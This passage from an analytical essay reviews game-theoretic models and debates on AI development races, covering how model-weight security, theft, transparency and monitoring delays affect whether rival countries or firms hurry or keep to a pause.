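Sharing knowledge with a follower may keep it from racing where paying it would not. If the leader pays the follower to stop, the gap between them widens with each new discovery, until the follower is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader can stop paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing before that point. The leader expects this and stops paying sooner still, so the deal can unravel from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to restart the race, so the leader keeps its promise.

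Stafford and Trager see a real-world example in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade. The final text promised the non-nuclear states help with civilian nuclear power, though historians disagree about how much that promise mattered. Some studies have found that states that receive civilian help are more likely to pursue weapons, so the knowledge a leader shares may bring the follower closer to building the weapons it agreed not to build.

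A deal in which a follower gives up its own research in exchange for the leader's discoveries works only if the leader has a moat. If the follower could steal or reverse-engineer those discoveries, the leader would have nothing to offer. Strong security may increase the prize for winning, but it also makes the deal possible.

### More parties with the technology

These models mostly cover the danger of the first deployment. Copying also gives more actors the technology, and each additional actor may increase the danger.

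A weaker moat can slow the race and still increase the total risk of disaster. Suppose a single company with a strong moat would rush out a product that carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. With a weaker moat, it has less reason to hurry, so it tests for longer and cuts the risk to 5 percent. If two followers then copy the product and each adds an independent 5 percent risk, the total risk is about 14 percent.

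The result depends on where the danger comes from. If all three use the same design and the danger is a flaw in it, the followers add no risk, and the total is 5 percent. This is close to Stafford and Trager's assumption that a follower runs no risk when using knowledge the leader has already tested. If the danger is that somebody will misuse the technology, each new holder adds to the risk, however carefully the leader tested. Fast followers are therefore more welcome when the main worry is a hasty design than when it is misuse of a working one.

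## The argument that securing AI models speeds up the race

In most of the models of a dangerous technology, a follower can't copy the leader's discoveries. AI developers have more to fear from copying, because rivals may steal their model weights. Most people who worry about dangerous AI therefore want developers to guard the weights closely, though some suspect that good security would also speed up the race.

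### From theft to haste

The argument applies W and L, the values of first and second place, to two countries racing for AGI.

1. If each country can steal the other's model as soon as it exists, the winner won't be alone with AGI for long. That lowers W.
2. The loser soon has AGI as well, so losing costs it less. That raises L.
3. When one country improves its security, W rises for that country and L falls for any rival that can no longer steal from it.
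4. Both countries then gain more by finishing first, so both have more reason to hurry.

Step 3 means that one country can raise the stakes for both by securing its models. In the 60-month example, suppose strong security gives the winner 24 months alone and weak security gives it three. If only country A has strong security, A earns 312 if it wins. If A loses, it can still steal from B, so it earns 114. B earns 144 if it wins and 72 if it loses.

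| Who has strong security | W − L for A | W − L for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| A only | 198 | 72 |
| Both | 240 | 240 |

The argument gives only the direction of one effect, so someone can accept all four steps and still think secure laboratories are better on balance.

In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan considers two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, Jordan sees no profit or military advantage in training one, so AGI would arrive only if some rich group paid for it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, whoever got to AGI first could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to race would be huge. The real world lies in between. Jordan thinks governments could almost certainly steal models from the biggest AI companies, criminals or rival companies possibly could, and most individuals couldn't. Each improvement in security reduces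 the number of possible thieves and makes investment more attractive.

Even if rivals could easily copy AI models, some incentive to develop them would remain. In Reinganum's model, firms did some research even when copying was as profitable as winning, because they couldn't count on a rival to succeed. A government might also want AGI for its own economy or defence, whether or not other governments had it too.

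Jordan noticed a bigger problem. If the argument were complete, investors would refuse to fund models that several governments could steal. Yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round, explicitly to build AGI. Jordan did not resolve this puzzle, and was equally puzzled that companies pay to develop models they then give away.

Investors may fund AI developers despite the risk of theft because they expect it to reduce their earnings only slightly. A government that steals a model probably won't sell it to the developer's customers, and it would need a great many chips to serve them. The stolen model also goes out of date when the developer finishes the next one. If this explains the investment, better security would add little to what investors expect to earn. Investors may instead expect security to improve before AGI arrives, in which case they are already racing for a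 prize they expect to be protected.

A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argued that a better model is worth much less when cheap models can do much of the same work. The reply was that companies invest heavily in AI even with the competition they already face. This is fair evidence that easy copying hasn't put investors off so far. It is weaker evidence about governments, which care about power as well as profit and have more to lose when a hostile government has the same model.

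### Theft as a way of checking

Some people who work on AI safety are unsure whether tighter security would make a race better or worse. They consider the moat less important than a second effect, which is that a country that can steal its rival's best model also knows how good that model is.

Suppose two countries have equally good AI, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be a disaster, each invests more to guard against that possibility. Each then sees the other's extra investment, can't tell that it is defensive, and invests more again. If each could see the other's best model, neither would have a reason to start this cycle. On this view, it would be best for the major powers to have access to each other's models.

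A country could instead let its rival use a model without handing over the weights, but the rival couldn't be sure that this was the country's best model or that nobody had deliberately weakened it. If the two countries solved that problem, they would get most of the calming effect without theft. The moat would remain, so a country would still have more reason to sprint than if its rival could take the model. People who argue for checking accept this, but think its calming effect outweighs the moat's effect of speeding up the race. They don't estimate the size of either effect.

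One comparison is with nuclear weapons, where knowing how many warheads the other side has makes both sides calmer. The comparison is imperfect, because a country can use a model it steals, whereas counting a rival's warheads only gives it information. A model that can do AI research also helps to build a better model, while a warhead is little help in building the next one. And a country with several thousand warheads gains little from more, but one that steals a powerful model and leaves it idle may fear that its rival is using the same model to pull ahead. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports a formal result in which transparency can help or do harm.

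### Theft and the leader's margin

The main argument for security is about how fast the leader has to go once a rival has its model. In one scenario from online debate on the subject, country X has an AI that can do about 90 percent of AI research. At full speed, X needs four months to train a much better model, and four more to train a superintelligent one, meaning one far more capable than any person. Country Y has copied X's current model, and X knows it. Y has a fifth of X's compute, so each step takes Y 20 months.

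Neither country is sure of these times. X's 80 percent confidence range is 2 to 8 months for each of its own steps and 5 to 80 months for each of Y's. Y's range is 10 to 40 months for each of its own steps and 1 to 16 months for each of X's. So X can count on only 5 months before Y might have superintelligence, but X needs 8 months at full speed. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping a promise to spend half its compute on safety, so both hurry.

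If Y hadn't obtained the weights, it would have needed another 12 to 24 months to build an equally good model. X could then count on 12 + 5 = 17 months, so it could spend half its compute on safety, finish in 16 months, and use the time to negotiate with Y about verification and sharing power.

There is a mistake in the scenario, because 5 to 80 months is the range for one step and Y has to take two. Doubling the lower figure gives X more time in both cases.

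| | Y has the weights | Y has to build its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Lead X can count on, as stated | 5 months | 17 months |
| Lead X can count on, with both steps | 10 months | 22 months |
| Time X needs at full speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Time X needs at half speed | 16 months | 16 months |

X still loses 12 months to the theft. But with the corrected figures, it has just enough time to finish at full speed, so its position is less desperate than the scenario suggests.

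In the scenario, both countries also think Y could easily finish first. To check this, we can treat each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. We assume that a country that is quick or slow at the first step is equally quick or slow at the second, that the two countries' speeds are independent, and that Y would need exactly 18 months to build its own version of the first model. X would then estimate Y's chance of finishing first as follows:

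| | Y has the weights | Y has to build its own model |
|---|---|---|
| X works at full speed | 9% | Less than 1% |
| X works at half speed | 22% | 4% |

A 9 percent chance is smaller than the scenario implies, and it would be smaller still if the research were equally hard or easy for both countries. But the scenario's main point holds, because slowing to half speed adds about 13 percentage points to X's risk of losing if Y has the weights, and about 4 if Y doesn't. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is longer.

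All this assumes that X would spend the extra time on safety and negotiation, but X might instead use it to gain as much power as possible in secret. The scenario's author was much more worried about that case and hoped that rules requiring X to report its progress publicly would make such a secret effort hard to get away with.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that all the money and talent America puts into AI would be wasted if China could steal the results. Jordan also starts from the premise that theft makes winning worthless, but infers that weak security discourages the race. Aschenbrenner takes the race as given and concludes that America must stop the theft.

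He worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research, just before an "intelligence explosion" in which such models rapidly build better ones. China could start its own explosion with the stolen model, and both countries would have to rush. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but one or two months would leave none. He expects China to skip precautions that a responsible American project would take, and worries that it could build more computing capacity than America, so a stolen model might put China ahead rather than level.

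Aschenbrenner wanted to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, the methods for training better models. He thought weights would matter most once models were very capable, and that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have done little for China. He thought algorithmic secrets mattered immediately, because companies were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI. He estimated that stealing these secrets would be worth at least as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. He thought stopping a determined state from stealing either would take a government-backed effort, with isolated data centres and security clearances for staff.

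Strict security also slows research. Aschenbrenner gives the example of measures that slow a laboratory by 10 percent. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, because a company that accepts the delay alone falls behind its competitors, although the country would be better off if all of them accepted it. In the scenario with countries X and Y, a 10 percent slowdown would add less than one month to X's eight months, while the theft would shorten its lead by twelve months.

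Security could be far more burdensome than this. A commenter on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, what do we do* thinks that sufficient security, if it is possible at all, would basically shut a laboratory down and leave the lead to someone who did without it. If so, security would slow the company that adopts it, regardless of how it affects the value of winning.

### Early and late security

Another reply to the moat argument is that governments won't leave AI unprotected forever, so the question is when strong security arrives. Suppose an American company, for commercial reasons, builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, but secures it poorly, and China steals it. The American government then imposes strict security on the company, and every later model is secure. America now has to race a rival with the same research tool. If strong security had come earlier, America would have had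 a longer lead and been better placed to negotiate a slowdown.

Late security produces a close rival and a well-protected prize, the combination in which a pause lost the most in the 60-month example. If strong security is coming anyway, it will protect the final prize whether it arrives early or late, and early security mainly keeps the rival further behind.

Models of multi-stage races complicate this reply. In the two-stage example, copying the first stage delayed the technology if firms expected the copying and sped it up if they didn't. Early security therefore speeds AI up if developers would otherwise hold back for fear of theft, and slows it down if they would have built the model anyway. Jordan's puzzle suggests they would have built it anyway. The Manhattan Project also went ahead while Soviet spies were copying its work, but its leaders didn't know how much the spies had taken.

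A company that suddenly needed security might pause its work to install it. People who want security early doubt that a company would do this if AI were advancing quickly. They would also rather save any pause until the leader had powerful AI to help with safety research.

Strong security may be a long way off. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most AI laboratories were at Security Level 2 or 3, and reaching Level 5, the level needed against the most capable states, could take five years of research and huge investment. Some doubt that a company can reach it while its models are connected to the internet and thousands of people have access. Without Level 5, security would mostly keep out weaker thieves. It would protect profits from rival companies and reduce the number of parties with the technology, but it would hardly change the stakes between America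 and China, since each could still steal from the other.

### Guarding weights and publishing research

Most arguments from 2025 and 2026 favour protecting the weights, though some of the people making them want everything else to be more open. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds a reason for security that doesn't depend on the race. A stolen model that can do AI research could keep improving itself, or other systems, for whoever has it. Jordan accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who mainly fears misuse, but he thinks obviously weak security might persuade companies not to create dangerous capabilities.

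People who want to stop AI development also want models secured. In *Import AI 421*, Clark describes a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, on the technical tools for slowing or stopping AI. These include making weights and research secrets hard to steal. An agreed halt would be difficult to enforce if anyone could copy the most advanced model and continue developing it.

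The *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) calls for both security and verification. America and China would each be able to see how the other was using its compute, without having to trust each other, and both would protect their model weights against theft by other states. The plan argues that a leak would greatly speed up covert projects and increase the risk of misuse. It doesn't treat either as necessarily fatal, but says security will probably be necessary once AI matches the best human experts.

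Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, described a verified deal of this kind in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The deal would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. It would also require total transparency about research. Aschenbrenner wanted to guard both the weights and the research secrets, but this deal would publish the secrets. Publishing them would remove much of the prize for getting ahead, as immediate publication does in Gan's model. Guarding the weights would still limit how many parties can use a dangerous model.

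*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies. The first company to automate AI research could gain a lead the others can't close, which forces them to race. The essay proposes reducing that pressure through transparency about the models that companies use internally. This is a way to get the benefit that others hoped theft would provide, without any theft.

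### Compute, detection and motive

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a thief can do, who knows about the theft and why the parties are racing.

| Argument | Compute | Detection | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security makes winning worthless | A thief has enough to benefit from the model | Developers expect theft | Profit, or power over rivals |
| Theft lets rivals check on each other | Chips matter more than weights | A thief can tell that it has the rival's best model | Fear of having fallen behind unawares |
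| Theft removes the leader's margin | The rival has a fifth of the leader's | The leader knows about the theft | Fear of the rival, and a wish to be careful |
| Aschenbrenner's case | China may build more than America | Both countries react at once | Military advantage, and more caution in America than in China |

The scenario with countries X and Y depends most on how much compute Y has. At the low end of X's estimates, Y needs 10 months for both steps if it has a fifth of X's compute. It would need only 2 months with as much compute as X, and 100 months with a fiftieth. Theft therefore threatens the leader's margin mainly when the thief is another large power. A small group that stole a model would hardly affect the race, but it might still do serious harm, because running a model takes far less compute than training its successor.

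If X doesn't notice the theft, it has no reason to speed up while Y catches up, so its lead shrinks without its knowledge. If X can't rule out a theft, it may rush even when nobody has stolen anything. Good security can therefore calm a leader by convincing it that its lead is real. The checking argument has a similar gap, since a theft informs only the thief. A country that is secure and can steal from its rival knows how far ahead or behind it is, but the rival doesn't.

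How much weak security can slow the race depends on why countries are racing. If they want AGI for benefits that last for decades, such as economic growth, a loser that steals it a few months later misses little, and the moat argument has force. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. If so, stealing the finished model would come too late to help the loser, and weak security wouldn't make losing much less frightening. Thefts during development would still narrow the gap between rivals.

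## Models of secrecy, monitoring and verification

Theft can give a country both its rival's model and knowledge of the rival's progress, and formal models mostly separate the two. They describe what changes when one party can see how far another has got, or whether it has stopped. Several also vary the prize for winning, so they offer a rough test of the claim that seeing a rival's position matters more than the moat.

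### Inspections that reveal too much

Agreements to limit weapons save both sides money, yet states rarely make them. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could remove this fear by letting its rival inspect anything. They argue that states refuse because inspectors would also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are inspecting.

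In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond with war or an arms race. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency.** The inspecting state must be likely enough to catch cheating that the other state doesn't try it. The faster arming works and the more it pays, the higher this chance has to be.
- **Security.** The inspectors must not learn so much that their own state would rather attack, or build up its own weapons, than keep the agreement.

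Suppose that peace without arming is worth 10 in total to the two states. In a conflict, the inspecting state would get 5 and the inspected state 3. The inspected state would instead get 8 if it had armed successfully. Each attempt to arm costs 0.2 and has a 20 percent chance of working, and both states discount the next period by 10 percent. Spies alone catch 10 percent of attempts. Inspections can catch more, but they may also shift the expected outcome of a conflict in the inspecting state's favour.

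| Shift for every extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | No limit |
| 0.2 | 28% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 34% |

In the last row, no level of inspection satisfies both conditions, so the states can't make a deal even though both would gain from one.

The value of arming successfully corresponds to the moat in this model. If it rises from 8 to 9, the workable range in the second row narrows from 28–71 percent to 45–61 percent. In the first row, inspectors would need to catch 36 percent of attempts instead of 24 percent, but a deal is still possible. Coe and Vaynman proved that if inspections reveal only whether a state is arming, the two sides can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. A state that is caught cheating immediately does no better than if it had armed without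 an agreement, and the agreement saves both sides the cost of arming.

How much inspections reveal depends on the weapon and the state. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning the material into bombs takes little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors might have to visit many military bases. A state with a free press and civilian-owned factories has less to lose from inspections than one that hides most of its affairs.

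Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States never got the assurance it wanted, and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The powers still agreed to limit large warships, which they could count by spying. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own, and the two sides accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk was small.

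These three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure includes all spending in those periods, some of which would probably have happened even if inspections had revealed no sensitive information. The cases are better evidence that the problem recurs in very different settings than they are of how much arming it caused.

### Knowing how close the race is

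Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that a race can become more dangerous when two countries discover that they are level. People who favour verification expect this discovery to calm the countries instead.

Their model takes over the payoffs and the trade-off between safety and performance from Armstrong and colleagues, with two states as the teams. In the earlier model the better performer always won. Here its chance of winning is

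1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how far a small lead settles it. A lead of 0.25 wins 73 percent of the time when m is 4, and 88 percent when m is 8.

The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The middle columns apply when both states know both capabilities.

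| Decisiveness | Nobody knows any capability | Both know they are level | Both know the gap is 0.5 | Both know the gap is 1 | Average when both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 40% | 15% | 43% |
| 8 | 40% | 75% | 56% | 19% | 63% |
| Any lead wins | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 67% |

States that know they are level can each gain a lot by cutting safety slightly, so both cut it. When the gap is wide, the leader can be careful and will probably still win. Races that are barely decisive are an exception. When m is 2, level states take every precaution, and the only danger comes from a state that knows it is behind and gambles by cutting safety.

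As in the earlier model, the states are safest when none of them knows any state's capability, including its own. But a state usually has some idea of its own capability, so the practical choice is between private information, where each state knows only its own capability, and public information, where each knows every state's. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less dangerous unless decisiveness is high.

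Even in a fully decisive race, whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on how much capability matters. Private information was more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' example with two teams and an enmity of 0.5. But if capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, their formulas give an 8 percent chance of disaster with private information and 23 percent with public information. Most teams in this case know that they are strong enough to win while being careful, and they become less careful only if they learn that their rival is just as strong.

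Decisiveness is a fair proxy for a moat that operates during the race, because a small lead may decide the outcome if the follower can't pick up the leader's methods but matters little if it can. Enmity is a proxy for a moat that protects the prize after the race. When both states know they are level, each one's safety is 2/(m × e), where m is decisiveness and e is enmity, so halving either one doubles their safety, up to a maximum of 1.

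In at least one example, shrinking the prize by weakening the moat reduces the danger more than letting rivals see each other's positions. In the fully decisive race with capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of 1, making capabilities public leaves the danger unchanged at 67 percent. Halving enmity after that lowers it to 42 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered cases where the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster. The more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state relies partly on the other to be careful.

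Because the model treats the race as a single choice, learning that the race is close can only intensify it. In the argument about verification, countries make a series of choices, so learning that they are level can also lead them to ease off.

### Seeing a rival stop

A party that wants to slow down may care less about its rival's exact position than about whether the rival is slowing down too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed until they decide to stop. A firm that stops can't start again, but it keeps earning from what it has already built. The danger comes from development and ends when both firms have stopped.

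Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Neither firm will then go beyond the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology stayed frozen at its current level. At that point, the extra profit from going further no longer makes up for the extra risk. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and stops as well. Each firm knows this, so neither has a reason to continue.

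The moat still affects how far away the limit is. In one of the paper's illustrations, two firms share a market that grows by about 35 percent with each year of technical progress. The risk of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows by about half every year. The table varies how much of the market a firm wins by being a year ahead.

| Market share with a one-year lead | Years until both firms stop | Chance of disaster by then |
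|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 62% | 2.5 | 58% |
| 73% | 3.5 | 78% |

With perfect monitoring the firms always stop, but a firm that gains more from a lead is willing to run more risk before stopping. So in this model, monitoring alone doesn't cancel the effect of a moat.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. News of a stop arrives at an average rate of ω per year, so the average delay is 1/ω years. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, so each would rather stop second. If the average delay is long enough, both may race forever, although both would like to stop together.

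The shortest average delay at which firms could race forever depends on the danger and the prize. In the paper's numerical example, a year of a firm's own progress raises its profit by 65 percent, a year of its rival's progress lowers it by 22 percent, and continued development carries a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. Racing forever is possible only if the average delay is more than 15 years. A stronger moat would lower this limit if it raised both the profit from a firm's own progress and the loss from its rival's, without changing how fast profits grow when both advance. Raising the gain from a firm's own progress from 65 percent to 146 percent in this way, for example, would cut the limit to about eight years.

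With faster news the firms do stop, but they may first go past the limit while each waits for the other to stop. In the example, if the average delay is one month, a firm gains about half a year's profit by stopping second instead of first. While both hold out, the danger to each firm outweighs that gain every month, so holding out is worthwhile only if the rival is likely to stop within a month. Fudenberg and Koh proved more generally that, once monitoring is fast enough, the firms go past the limit on average by an amount of the order of 1/ω, so halving the delay roughly halves the overshoot.

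#### Three levels of trust

Faster monitoring is less reliable when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger. Let trust be the chance that the rival is a rational firm, which would stop if it saw the other stop. With an average delay of two years, the numerical example has three levels:

- Below 9 percent trust, both firms race until there is a disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together at once, or they may race forever.
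- Above 17 percent, a firm will stop first if it thinks its rival is likely enough to keep holding out, so two rational firms become less and less likely to race forever as trust rises.

These percentages are low because racing is very dangerous in the example. A firm that stops alone loses only 0.44 years' profit compared with racing on, because a disaster would probably have ended its profits soon anyway.

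Suppose trust, the probability that the rival is rational, is about 8 percent, or odds of about 1 to 11. To justify risking 0.44 years of current profit, a firm needs to gain at least 11 times as much, about 4.8 years' profit, if the rival is rational. The table shows two possible gains in years of current profit.

| Average delay | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing on | Result |
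|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.4 | 1.4 | Stop together, or race forever |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Race forever |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 6.5 | Stopping first pays |

When a firm needs years to learn that its rival has stopped, it gains little by waiting for proof, because it risks disaster in the meantime. The firms can then agree to stop on the same day. When the delay falls to a year, the risk of waiting is small enough that each firm prefers to wait, so neither stops. When the delay falls to three months, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon. Even then, Fudenberg and Koh don't rule out that both race forever, though by their formula the chance of this is at most 56 percent if both firms are rational.

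Better detection can therefore break an agreement before detection is good enough to make the agreement unnecessary. At 8 percent trust, the harmful range in this example is a detection delay of about 7 to 28 months. The range depends on the parameters and matters only to parties that trust each other very little. A government that wants to help two rivals stop would still do well to check whether a modest improvement in monitoring is better than none.

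### Progress that stays hidden until release

AI companies can observe each other's released models but not the ones they use internally. Fudenberg and Koh add this limit to their model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can slow down and speed up again. Rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a fixed delay, when the firm releases the result, and profits and danger also arise only then.

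The threat of a permanent race again keeps the firms from racing. But a firm that cheats keeps the lead it builds before its rival detects the cheating, so restraint lasts only if detection is fast enough that this lead is worth less than continued cooperation.

The table gives the longest delay at which firms can still keep pacing. It uses the earlier example of this model, with the same strong and weak moats.

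| Yearly risk beyond safety | Strong moat | Weak moat |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5 months | 8 months |
| 5% | 16 months | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 3.8 years | 13.9 years |

Firms can tolerate at least twice as much secrecy with the weak moat. At a risk of 5 percent, a 16-month delay with a strong moat is equivalent to a delay of more than three years with a weak one. Shortening the delay and weakening the moat are substitutes here, and if the moat is weak enough, firms may not need to inspect each other's laboratories. Once the risk is above 25 percent a year, the agreement holds even with the strong moat, however long the delay.

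Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their work. The evaluator would only have to report how capable the internal models are, not how the firm built them.

### How a pause uses up its own margin

The time a party has to respond to cheating may shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies two countries that agree to pause AI development for 36 months but continue their safety research. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep adding chips. A country that cheats late in the pause can therefore move much faster than one that cheats at the start.

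The follower in this model is six months behind. It progresses through its own research and through spillovers, which fade as it catches up with a leader that has paused. A follower that gets 80 percent of its progress from spillovers takes about twice its original lag to catch up. The time falls to about 1.4 times the lag if half of its progress comes from spillovers, and to the lag alone if it relies entirely on its own research. A leader facing a follower that only copies can therefore pause for longer than its lead.

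In Gan's example, spillovers provide 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, and the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Each country values the agreement at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. A country caught cheating in time gets only the value of the race, so it will keep to the agreement if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. At that chance, the expected value of cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the value of the agreement.

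Monitoring has to provide that 32 percent chance before the follower catches up. Having less time requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement before paying for monitoring. The table assumes that compute doubles every six months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
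| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

After month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, although the leader is as far ahead as it was on the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, the last month the example covers. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would end eight months earlier, because restarting would use up part of its response time.

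A lead gives the leader time to respond to cheating. If a follower six months behind had the leader's compute and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring. If two countries were equally capable and any lead were enough to win, neither would have time to respond. They could sign an agreement only if a cheat needed a lead of at least about seven months to do lasting damage.

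Verified safety research also extends the agreement. If the follower commits to matching the leader's safety work, the pause becomes safer, so both countries will give up more to keep it, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the same example the leader would still finish first, at month 39.6, after restarting on schedule. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. When Gan used the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, the agreement could hold only between months 6 and 10. Before month 6, racing was so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart wasn't credible.

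As compute grows, a detection standard that is good enough at the start of a pause becomes too slow, unless monitoring gets cheaper or safety research makes the agreement more valuable. The direction of this effect is more certain than its timing.

### Moats and monitoring together

Followers in these models, unlike those in the patent-race models, never copy a finished technology. The moat appears as the size of the prize, the strength of a lead or the speed of spillovers.

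| Model | Closest thing to a moat | What the parties can see | Value of a check that reveals no secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coe and Vaynman | Gain from arming successfully | Whether the rival is arming | Makes a deal possible however large the gain |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Decisiveness and enmity | How capable the rival is | Depends on whether it shows that the race is close |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Profit from a lead | Whether the rival has stopped | Is enough, but more speed can hurt when trust is low |
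| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Profit from a lead | The rival's progress, after a delay | Is enough if it shows how capable internal models are |
| Gan | Speed of spillovers and value of winning | Whether the rival has secretly restarted | Preserves the time to respond |

All five models therefore contain some version of both effects, but none connects them. A country that tightens its security slows spillovers, which gives it longer to respond to cheating but also increases the prize for winning. Gan notes that a wider lead might have opposing effects, but treats them separately.

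We can compare the effects of security and monitoring by changing the numbers in Gan's example, where each country values control of the technology at 4, on top of 1 for surviving. If better security halves the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the agreement lasts until about month 23 instead of month 19. If the same security also raises the value of control from 4 to 5, the agreement ends at about month 19 again. Raising the value of control without slowing the follower's learning would end it at about month 14. Halving the cost of monitoring has a bigger effect than either change, extending the agreement to month 31.8 even when control is worth 5.

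These results give some support to the view that verification matters more than the moat, but only when the parties are trying to keep an agreement. The model of a fully decisive race supports the opposite view, because its states have no agreement to enforce and seeing each other's capabilities helps less than shrinking the prize.

Inspections that reveal a rival's methods may speed up spillovers and so shorten the response time they are meant to protect. Checking only whether a rival is staying within an agreed limit avoids this. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two states cut safety when they learn that they are level, and a check of this kind needn't reveal that.

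Verification that reveals no secrets leaves the moat in place, so each party still has as much to gain by winning. Coe and Vaynman can ignore this because arming in their model wastes resources that both states would rather keep. But developing AI may be profitable even when a rival does the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race if the danger is low enough, even when each can see everything the other does.

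## Laboratory experiments on racing

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same race twice with different prizes. The players are usually students, and their pay depends on how well their imaginary firms do. They may not behave as the models assume, so experiments can test whether people hurry more when the prize for coming first is larger, and whether leaders ease off.

### Changing what rivals earn

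To test the effect of a moat, an experiment has to vary what a firm gets when it isn't the sole leader, and two of the studies described here do this.

In *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, Isaac and Reynolds (1988) had players decide how much to spend on research, with chance deciding who made the invention. They varied the number of rivals and how much of the invention's value the winner kept. Larger groups spent more in total, as Loury's model predicts, and players' typical spending was close to the equilibrium level.

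Isaac and Reynolds's result on the winner's share is harder to use. They write in their abstract that appropriability is "inversely related to R&D spending". Taken literally, this means players spent more when the winner kept less. Spillovers can have that effect, as Katz and Ordover noted, but in the Lee and Wilde race, giving the loser half as much as the winner nearly halves each firm's effort. The sentence in the abstract may also be worded the wrong way round. The result is weak evidence for either view, although no other experiment here addresses the question so directly.

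*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) tested the step-by-step model, in which a firm has to catch up with its rival before it can lead. Players paid for research, and each success moved their firm's technology up one step. The treatments varied how much two firms earned when their technology was equally good, and lower earnings represented fiercer competition.

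When competition was fiercer, players whose firms were level invested significantly more, and those who were behind invested less. The drop was larger when the race was short. Both results match the model. Fiercer competition also left fewer pairs of firms level.

Moats can therefore affect racing in different ways. If customers are so locked in that two equally good firms can both charge high prices, neither has much reason to pull ahead, and a laggard has more reason to catch up. A patent that keeps the laggard out altogether has the opposite effect. The experiment covers only the first kind of protection, because its competition treatments changed what firms earned once they were level, not how easily a laggard could copy.

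### Leaders, followers and level rivals

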